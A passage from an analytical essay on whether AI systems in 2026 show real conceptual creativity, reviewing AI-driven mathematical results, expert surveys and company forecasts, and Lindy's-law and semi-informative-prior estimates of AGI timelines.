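The speed-up appears to be larger at Anthropic. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators examined the company's internal evidence. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration, and they saw no bottleneck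 that would stop it from continuing.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from ideas and how much from faster coding and more experiments, which could double progress without any new concepts.

The gains can be large on a task with a clear score. In a small METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

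Reports like these have changed some minds about creativity. Jack Clark had considered it a key factor in how soon AI could improve itself, and at the start of 2026 he wrote that AI systems hadn't yet shown it "in a transformative and major way". By October he had seen TasteVal and a year of AI results in mathematics, and he now thinks it more likely that full recursive self-improvement will become possible in 2027.

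TasteVal supports only part of this change of view. It is good evidence that AI can manage a research project once somebody has set the goal, but it contains no example of an invention, so the evidence for creativity must come mainly from the mathematics. AI might still improve itself considerably by tuning and recombining existing methods. That would bring AGI closer if the remaining ideas are the ordinary kind that Demski expects, but it might only produce better language models if they are as deep as Benson-Tilsen thinks.

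### How to recognise a new paradigm

A new paradigm is a method of building AI that differs from today's language models as much as they differ from earlier methods. To show that AI can originate one, a system would have to choose the problem itself and propose a method that people hadn't suggested to it. The method would have to do something that language models can't do at any affordable scale, such as learning an unfamiliar branch of mathematics from a few textbooks and building on it for months. As in an Einstein test, people should also report how many of the system's other proposals they discarded.

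A more measurable sign would be an AI-designed method whose advantage grows as models get larger. The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with computing power, whereas many small refinements give about the same gain at every size. A method that followed the transformer's pattern would probably be more than a refinement. But it may look mediocre in a 40-hour experiment on one chip, so a system that is good at TasteVal might learn to discard it.

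Researchers could test a model's judgement about paradigms without asking it to invent one. They could show it real proposals from 2016, including some that led to the transformer and many that led nowhere, and ask which ones deserve funding. Unlike the pairs in TASTE, these proposals have known outcomes. But every strong model has already read about those outcomes in its training data, and models whose training data ends early enough are still small.

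A safer test would use proposals whose outcomes nobody knows yet. A model could rank this month's papers on new ways of building AI, and experts could do the same, with both lists sealed for three years. Testers could then train models with each method at several sizes and see which methods improved relative to the others as the models grew. This would be slow and expensive, but it would measure judgement against results instead of popularity. It would cover only published work, and the companies that can afford the largest experiments keep many of their methods secret.

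## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show

Open problems in mathematics are a good test of creativity because a model can't have copied the answers and a proof is either right or wrong. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of results from AI systems and from people working closely with them. That was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

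### What the count covers

djbinder ranked the problems by how often papers mention them. Nobody chose them with AI in mind, which is an advantage, because a company can announce whichever problems its model happened to solve. But the ranking measures fame, and a problem can be famous because it is old or easy to state. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems differently, by having language models compare them in pairs and judge which is more important. The results look impressive on that list too. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that they included proofs for 90 of the 500.

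djbinder found no support for the idea that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Many people had suspected this because a single exception refutes a general claim and a computer can try many candidates. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The proportion in OpenAI's October release was about the same as for the AI results, at 78 out of 372.

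The failures matter as well. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in the summer, the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success (Willison, 2026). According to the October release, the model attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven and fully solved about one in seventeen. Almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

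Success was rarer in a test where outsiders chose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%). Human mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try, so a low success rate doesn't show a lack of creativity. But the models may have solved the problems that needed the least new thinking, and we can only find out by examining individual cases.

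### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an AI system refuted his conjecture about the answer. The details of the argument show what sort of idea the system had.

A square grid of $n$ points spaced one unit apart has nearly $2n$ pairs at distance one, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős got more pairs by choosing a longer distance and shrinking the grid until that distance became one. A point well inside the original grid has eight others at distance $\sqrt5$, because $5=1^2+2^2$. It has 16 at distance $\sqrt{65}$, because 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, and 32 at distance $\sqrt{1105}$.

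The doubling comes from prime factors, since $65=5\times13$ and $1105=5\times13\times17$. If you allow complex numbers, where $i$ is the square root of $-1$, each of these primes splits into two factors, as in $5=(2+i)(2-i)$. You can build a step of the right length by taking one factor from each prime, so every extra prime doubles the number of steps. But the primes get larger, so each doubling requires a bigger expansion of the grid than the last. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better.

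The refutation uses larger number systems in place of the complex whole numbers:

1. In a suitable system, each number has $d$ different positions in the plane at once, and one small prime can split into $d$ pairs of factors. That gives $2^d$ combinations from a single prime, where Erdős got two.
2. Only some combinations give usable steps, and in most families of number systems the usable share shrinks too fast as $d$ grows. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed how to construct endless towers of number systems in which it shrinks slowly enough.
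3. Going up such a tower, the arrangement needs about $A^d$ points, and a typical point has at least $B^d$ neighbours at the chosen distance, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed numbers greater than 1.
4. Every usable step has the same length in all $d$ positions. You can therefore keep just one position for each number, which puts all the points in an ordinary plane, and the distances stay equal.

The number of neighbours is then at least

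$$B^d=n^{\delta},\qquad \delta=\frac{\log B}{\log A},$$

and the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as $n^{1+\delta}$. If $A$ were 1,000 and $B$ were 2, $\delta$ would be about 0.1. Any fixed $\delta$ above zero refutes the conjecture.

Erdős posed the question, and the AI system supplied the main idea. Mathematicians already understood the grid in terms of prime factors, and the towers had been in textbooks for decades. The new insight was that the towers solve the shortage of small primes. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) likewise traces the ideas to a distant branch of mathematics. People must have understood the result quickly, because they reused its techniques on other problems within days and improved it within weeks.

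This is a very good example of combining, in Boden's sense. According to 张, Sendhil Mullainathan called it a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions and didn't find the answer by brute force. He also noted that, unlike Einstein's leap, it drew together ideas already in the literature. The case fits Ord's account of creativity too, since the solution adds dimensions to a flat problem, which is close to the hyperpolation he thought generative AI did badly. However, number theorists routinely change number systems, so the model had plenty of examples of that move to learn from.

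### Who supplied the main idea

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, and it doesn't rely on random choices. Computer scientists had wanted such a method for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and described their own work as checking, simplifying and clarifying. Their statement is believable because researchers seldom give away credit for solving a famous problem.

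The result was also mainly an advance in knowledge, because a method this fast may have existed since 2002. That year, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that no other method based on comparing costs could be more than a constant factor faster, but nobody could determine how fast their algorithm was. If the new method works by comparing costs, as the classic form of the problem requires, the 2002 algorithm is at least as fast to within a constant factor.

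Other cases are less clear. Epoch AI keeps a list of open problems to track what AI can solve. It refused to credit AI with one solution after an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning. Another author said people had made some of the most important decisions.

Companies have the opposite incentive to Khanna and his colleagues. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). A similar dispute after an 88-hour run by OpenAI's agents in September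 led Awan to ask what counts as an AI discovery (*Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, 2026). Physicists wrote down the equations of Yang–Mills theory in 1954, and mathematicians turned its consistency into a precise problem. If much of the proof's strategy also came from them, the proof is a great feat of reasoning but poor evidence that a machine can find the decisive idea.

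### Whether any new concepts appeared

The exponent of matrix multiplication is a stronger case. It measures how fast the work of multiplying tables of numbers grows with their size. With the method taught in schools, doubling the number of rows and columns takes eight times as much work, an exponent of 3. Decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. OpenAI's model proved that it is exactly 9/4, so even with the best possible method, doubling the rows and columns of very large tables takes about 4.8 times as much work. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

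Many experts had guessed wrong, so the model can't simply have filled in the details of what everyone believed. The second half of the proof is more surprising than the first, because people had found faster methods before, but none of their impossibility proofs had ruled out an exponent of 2. The model needed a far more powerful argument than any of those. It probably used a new concept, though known tools can also produce very strong theorems.

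The work on the Riemann hypothesis shows that a result can astonish specialists without containing any idea they would call radically new. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is that the zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line, apart from some uninteresting ones. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof that they at least stay out of a quarter of the strip where they could have been. The mathematician Frank Calegari said no one had imagined proving this without proving the whole hypothesis. Yet Leech and colleagues point out that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. It does also include a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. Six weeks later Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

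The best candidate for a new concept is a code in an OpenAI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in computer science. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no efficient method can reliably get any closer to the best answer than the standard one does (assuming that some problems are hard to solve but easy to check). Proofs in this area depend on codes that spell out a short message at enormous length, so that a test can detect cheating by reading only a few symbols. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. When the model found one, she told her husband that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the codes that researchers normally use. Aaronson (2026) published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* along with news of the proof.

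She also called the paper horribly written and thought there might still be a proof with a more natural code. The model had invented a new code, but people already knew they needed one and roughly what it had to do. This goes beyond combining familiar ideas, though it is a smaller step than coming up with the idea of using codes in such proofs.

### A record set with an old technique

A different kind of success came in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve is an equation such as $y^2=x^3-2$, and mathematicians look for solutions in whole numbers and fractions. One solution is $x=3$, $y=5$. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at $x=129/100$, which gives another solution, and repeating this step gives infinitely many more. The rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions you need to generate all the others, which is 1 for this curve.

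Claude found curves of rank at least 30 and 31, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that it took only days to beat the record. The previous human advance had taken 18 years. By November the record was at least 32. However, Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traced the successful technique to work by Noam Elkies in 2006. Nobody knows yet whether ranks have an upper limit, and a new record does little to settle that question.

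In Boden's terms this is exploration, since people had defined the space and shown how to search it. One example is not enough to judge all of 2026's results, but an assessment of the year should include it. If the other results resembled it, they would support the view that AI contributes only speed and persistence.

### Is it all search?

Stewartson (2026) argues in *Mathocalypse* that chatbots solve all these problems by brute force, trying endless combinations of existing mathematical constructs until something works.

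AI systems make too few attempts to find these proofs by trying combinations blindly. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical result in the October release took between 1 and 20 million tokens. At 1,000 tokens a page, 20 million tokens are enough to write a 60-page proof about 330 times. If every page required only one choice among ten ways to continue, there would be $10^{60}$ possible proofs. A system that finds a correct one in at most a few hundred attempts must be very good at judging which combinations are worth trying.

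In Sutton's terms, such a system is good at evaluation as well as variation. Lean can check a finished proof but not whether an unfinished strategy is promising, so the model has to judge that itself. It presumably learned how through reinforcement learning on checkable problems. There are also some signs of selective retention. Four other papers in the October release cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof of another famous conjecture depends on two new theorems from the same batch. But the release doesn't show that these discoveries changed the model's weights, so this isn't yet the continual learning that Sutton wants.

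Sceptics can make a milder claim, that AI searches only within human concepts, but whether this is true depends on what counts as "within". Any proof in Lean breaks down into definitions and rules that people wrote, so every AI proof in Lean fits the claim automatically. The most original human mathematics would fit it too. In the 1950s and 60s Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry around objects called schemes, which he defined using existing notions. If schemes count as a combination of old concepts, the claim doesn't distinguish machines from people.

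A useful version of the claim has to rule something out, as some earlier versions did. In 2025 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that none of these systems had ever told us something interesting that we didn't already know (quoted in Live Science). That statement was clear enough to test, and it has since become false. The prediction about counterexamples was also clear enough to test, and djbinder's count went against it.

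One version of the bottleneck claim that hasn't failed yet is that no AI system will introduce a definition that mathematicians adopt for their own work. The unit distance result doesn't refute it, because people reused the result's techniques rather than adopting a new concept from it. The code in the Unique Games proof might refute it if researchers start using that code elsewhere. In a few years, mathematicians could test the claim by looking for AI-made definitions in papers on unrelated problems.

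### Solving problems and building theories

Mathematicians often distinguish answering questions from building theories that make those questions easy. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia for a machine-learning startup, gives a personal example in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026). The theorem he considers his second-best result takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. The difficult part was thinking of the preliminaries. He quotes the geometer Bill Thurston, who said that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

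Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes how mathematicians normally work on an open problem. They try examples, guess at intermediate results, discover why the guesses are wrong and gradually work out the right definitions. He complains that people now paste the problem into a chatbot and wait an hour or two. Those people have skipped the work, but the model may have done it. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI published a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results.

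Mathematicians who looked through the release noticed that its solutions were creative but also relied on mathematicians' work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer says that two "deeply creative" solutions use a trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a different field. The two problems have very little in common. Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to decide which conjectures are good. Henry Wilton calls open problems a resource that the community built up over decades or even centuries. Even existing problems may need work before anyone can solve them. Erdős stated some of his ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website about Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of each.

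The AI systems had little chance to show that they could pose good questions, because people gave them questions to answer. The lack of new theories is therefore weak evidence that they can't build any. Big theories are also rare, and a six-month gap between them would be normal for human mathematicians.

But more famous problems were solved in those six months than in the previous 34 years, and over those years mathematicians also produced major new concepts, such as the perfectoid space, which Peter Scholze introduced around 2011 and number theorists quickly adopted. If theory-building had accelerated as much as problem-solving, there should be several AI-made concepts of that importance by now. OpenAI's papers may contain some that nobody has noticed, since Aaronson thought that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a person when they came out. Even so, the difference suggests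 that current systems are considerably better at answering questions than at reorganising a subject.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the October release for another reason. They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their thinking. They call the release industrial pollution because it uses up the limited attention of the people who do this. Brumfiel (2026), in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, similarly asks whether anyone will ever understand the new AI proof for a century-old problem. This is a serious worry about mathematics as a human activity, but it doesn't show that the machine lacked an idea, just as the decades others took to prove Ramanujan's formulas don't show that the formulas were uncreative.

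### Fields without a proof checker

AI's success in mathematics may make it look more capable in other fields than it is, because a program can check mathematical answers very easily, both during training and afterwards. The benchmarks also tend to use problems that can be checked this way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, for example, includes only those whose solutions a program can verify.

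Even within mathematics, some valuable work has no such check. After an argument over a planned AI contest at the California Institute of Technology, the student organisers changed its aim from solving open problems to finding better proofs of known results, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*. One proof on their list is more than 250 pages long. Lean can check whether a replacement proof is correct, but not whether it makes clear why the theorem is true.

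The difficulty is greater in physics. The AI systems of 2026 solved mathematical problems about theories that people had invented, including Yang–Mills theory and the physics of black holes, but they produced no new physical theory comparable to relativity. Unlike a theorem, which only has to follow from its axioms, a theory of nature can be consistent and still false. Experiments may take decades to settle the question, and several theories often fit all the existing data. 张 gives the example of Max Planck, who had a formula that matched measurements of the light from hot objects quite well. He kept asking why it worked, though no score could have shown that the question was worth so much effort, and this led him to the idea that energy comes in packets.

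Other sciences fall between these extremes. Genewein and colleagues list a system in which AI agents compare hypotheses with one another to find new uses for existing drugs. Laboratories can test the most promising ones, but each test takes far more time and money than checking a proof, so the system gets fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

The search for a missing idea about AI is also somewhere in between. Researchers can state some of the problems fairly clearly, such as how to make a model keep learning, and can test proposals on small models within days. But someone still has to decide which problem separates present systems from AGI, and no program can check that decision.

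## From a missing idea to a date

In a 2025 survey, about three-quarters of the AI researchers who answered a question about scaling doubted that it would lead to AGI. The question didn't ask for a date, so you can't get one from this result, which people often cite as evidence that AGI is far off, without estimating how long it will take to find whatever is missing.

### What researchers say when asked

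The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran the survey for a report on the future of the field, and 475 people responded. AAAI (2025) asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". They probably numbered well under 475, because respondents answered questions only on the themes they chose. About 55% chose reasoning, for example, and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI. Of all respondents, 67% were affiliated mainly with academia and 19% with corporate research, and about 20% were students.

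Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. The society worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason at length were only just appearing, so some respondents may have counted reinforcement learning on checkable problems as a current approach and others as a new one. One person might also choose "unlikely" at 5% and another at 30%.

The answers on reasoning suggest what these researchers thought was missing. Of those who chose that theme, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning they would use explicit rules and logic. That view has held up only partly. Many of the AI systems that proved theorems in 2026 used symbolic software to check their proofs, but neural networks came up with the proofs.

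In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 27% of AI experts agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 31% therefore agreed with neither statement. Some of them were probably undecided, but evidently many experts think AGI needs something new without concluding that it can be ignored.

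The two opinions tend to go together, though. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers gave existing paradigms an average of 3.57, while academics and engineers gave them less than 2.5. The safety researchers were also much less inclined to think that AGI is too far away to worry about.

The best-known surveys about dates come from AI Impacts, a research group. Its 2023 survey produced the 2047 median for machines that outperform people at every task, and a 10% chance by 2027. Sarma and colleagues point out that this median was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey only a year before, and that framing the same question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, because most of its respondents had never seen a model that could reason at length.

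More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results from April and May 2026. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, with a median year of 2047.

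These dates are for a system that can beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An AI could have the full range of human abilities for years before it met all of those conditions. Strictly speaking, the question is whether most of the panel will agree that such a system exists.

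Questions about a panel's future opinion are easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panellists would describe AI progress up to 2030 as "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone certain that progress would be borderline, with 23 panellists in 100 calling it rapid, would also have answered 23%. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

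### Forecasts from inside the companies

The people who run AI companies mostly expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shortened his forecast twice in 2026, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, and in October two to three, or between late 2028 and late 2029. He was using his strict definition of AGI, the one behind the Einstein test.

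Hassabis nevertheless thinks that present models lack something. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026) reports that he expects AGI to differ from them in its ability to think consistently and come up with original ideas. He still has one of the shortest timelines in the field because he expects somebody to supply the missing parts soon. In October he said that he saw hard things ahead but no insurmountable obstacles.

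His colleague Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, is even more optimistic, though about a weaker target. On 25 November he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally estimating it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can, which doesn't require matching Einstein. Unusually, Legg has kept to much the same date since at least 2011, when he centred his forecast on 2028.

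Other experts have moved towards these views. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some now think superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people, could arrive as soon as 2027 because AI is speeding up research. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the average forecast in February on Metaculus, a site where anyone can make predictions, was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

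Company leaders know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have investors to impress. Their recent forecasts have been fairly accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When the leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

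In LEAP, for example, experts predicted the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the tasks take a human expert. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models. The panel also underestimated progress in mathematics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026.

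This is a good reason to trust the slower forecasters less about next year's models, but a weaker reason to trust the faster ones about AGI. Todd's comparison covers a period in which existing methods kept improving, so anyone who assumed that they would keep improving would have done well. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, skill at extending trends may help little in predicting when someone will have it. Knowing more about the technology does not settle the matter either. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

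### When there is no trend to extend

Many of the most detailed forecasting models extend a trend too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Their preferred method starts from the gain in those engineers' speed from using AI, which is 0.5 if AI makes them 1.5 times as fast. They estimate how long this gain takes to double and extend the trend until it reaches the level they associate with full automation.

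This is a reasonable way to forecast the automation of coding, which probably doesn't require anybody to understand creativity. But someone who believes in a conceptual bottleneck can accept the whole forecast and still expect the companies to end up with excellent automatic programmers that can't invent explanations. Predicting when a missing idea will arrive requires a method that works with nothing to measure beforehand.

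The blogger Scott Alexander proposed one in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how different the successful method would have to be. He compares AI methods to species on an evolutionary tree. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but won't be language models. On that view, the branch leading to AGI splits off just before the transformer, and reaching AGI would take another idea about as big as the transformer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a mixture of deep learning and something else, which might take an idea as big as deep learning.

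Alexander then applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will, at the median, last as long again. Here, what has lasted is the period without a comparable idea. If $t_0$ years have passed since the last one, the chance of another within the next $t$ years is

$$P=\frac{t}{t_0+t}.$$

You can derive this by assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two big ideas. If the gap lasts $T$ years, the fraction that has already passed, $t_0/T$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next idea arrives within $t$ years if $T$ is no more than $t_0+t$, which means the fraction is at least $t_0/(t_0+t)$. The chance of that is $1-t_0/(t_0+t)$, which equals the formula above.

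Alexander considers the transformer and deep learning. The table also includes a case for Deutsch, who wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress towards AGI in sixty years.

| Last comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance after | 75% chance after | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 27 years | 53% |
| Deep learning (about 2010) | 16 | about 5 years | 48 years | 38% |
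| None since AI research began (1956) | 70 | about 23 years | 210 years | 12.5% |

A transformer-sized idea has a one-in-four chance of arriving within three years and a one-in-four chance of taking more than 27. Alexander stresses that even someone who is sure AGI needs an idea as big as the transformer or deep learning should give that idea a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years, which is about when many people who believe in scaling expect AGI.

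### Putting the cases together

Few people are certain which case is true, so weighting each one makes sense. The weights below are only illustrative. The top row has 80% rather than 100% because scaling could work but take longer than ten years, or the money could run out.

| Case | Weight | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new idea needed | 40% | 80% | 32% |
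| One idea as big as the transformer | 40% | 53% | 21% |
| An idea unlike anything since 1956 | 20% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Total | 100% | | about 56% |

If you become certain that AGI needs a new idea, the top row drops out. With the other two rows kept in the same proportion, the total falls to 39%. That is a real change, but much smaller than the difference between "soon" and "not in our lifetimes". How big you think the idea is matters more. If you put 10% on the top row, 30% on the middle row and 60% on the bottom row, Deutsch's case, the total is 31%. It falls to 12.5% only if you are completely confident in the bottom row.

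The calculation treats the discovery of the idea as the arrival of AGI, and assumes that one idea will be enough. Both assumptions make the answer too high. The formula estimates when somebody will have an idea as important as the transformer, but that may not be the idea AGI requires. On the view Alexander is granting, the transformer itself wasn't enough.

Suppose AGI needs two such ideas, and nobody can look for the second until they have the first. If the wait for each follows the formula with $t_0=9$, the chance of having both within ten years is about 20%, compared with 53% for one. For three ideas it is about 6%. If researchers can look for two ideas at the same time, the chance is 28%. If each new idea has an even chance of being the last one needed, the chance of having them all within ten years is about 32%, which would reduce the total in the table from 56% to 47%.

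You can get almost any low probability by adding more steps. The essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the chances of many necessary steps in software, hardware and politics. One reader objected that the steps are correlated. For example, cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production tend to come together, so the chance of getting both is higher than the product of their separate chances. The method is sound if every probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, as the essay intends. But it is hard to imagine how likely the tenth step would be if the first nine had succeeded, and people who don't raise their later estimates enough will get a total that is far too low.

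A new idea also takes time to develop. The transformer appeared in 2017 and ChatGPT five years later. If the next idea also needed five years, it would have to arrive in the first five of the ten years, and the chance of it arriving in time would fall from 53% to 36%. Alexander replies that most of those five years went into scaling up, and that the companies now have the chips. This is partly right, because a company could train a promising new design at great scale within months if it suits the same chips and data. But somebody first has to notice that the design is promising, which took 16 years for backpropagation. Some of that delay may already have passed, though, because the idea may be in a paper that few people have read.

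### More people looking

Alexander thinks Lindy's law probably gives dates that are too late, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. Researchers find the easy ideas first, which slows a field down, but fields also tend to attract more people. He thinks these effects usually cancel out, but that AI research is now growing faster than usual and AI systems are beginning to contribute to it.

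A growing number of researchers can raise these chances a lot. If each year of one researcher's work has the same chance of producing the idea, and the number of researchers doubles every five years, you can apply Lindy's law to the total amount of work instead of to the calendar. For a transformer-sized idea, the chance within ten years rises from 53% to 81%. In Deutsch's case it rises from 12.5% to 75%, because the next ten years would contain three times as much work as all the years since 1956. A reader's comment on *Report on Semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes the related point that the median wait in an exponentially growing field is only about one doubling.

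A strong Deutschian objection to this is that if the whole field is working on the wrong problem, hiring a million more people brings the answer no closer. Only effort to understand what an explanation is counts, and that effort may not have grown much since 1956. Benson-Tilsen's view that deep ideas come from rare people leads to a similar conclusion. Most of the disagreement about the 70-year case is therefore about whether work on language models has any chance of leading to the missing idea by accident. It probably has some, since a researcher who spends years finding out why models fail at a task may learn what the task requires.

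AI systems that do research would add to the total in the same way. For now, they would probably add less than their speed suggests, because they are still poor at choosing questions.

### Counting the failures since 1956

Tom Davidson developed a more careful version of this reasoning in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He asks you to imagine that you went into isolation in 1956. Each year you learn only how many people were working on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether they had built AGI yet. He then asks how likely you should think it is that they will succeed by 2036.

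He begins with a rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains, the model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Laplace's rule initially treats every value of that chance as equally likely. After $n$ failures in a row, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n+2)$. With 64 failures by 2020, the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is about 20%. Lindy's law gives $16/80$, or 20%.

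Davidson thinks this is too high, because Laplace's rule implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the very first year. He lets the user choose a more sensible starting point. If the chance in the first year is 1 in $X$, his preferred version of the model gives

$$P=\frac{t}{(n+X-1)+t}$$

as the chance of success within $t$ years, after $n$ years of failure. This is Lindy's law with $X-1$ imaginary years of failure added to the real ones. Laplace's rule is the case where $X=2$.

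To choose $X$, Davidson considers how often other ambitious projects have succeeded, such as technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. He then measures effort in other ways:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-year chance | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
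|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researchers' working years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

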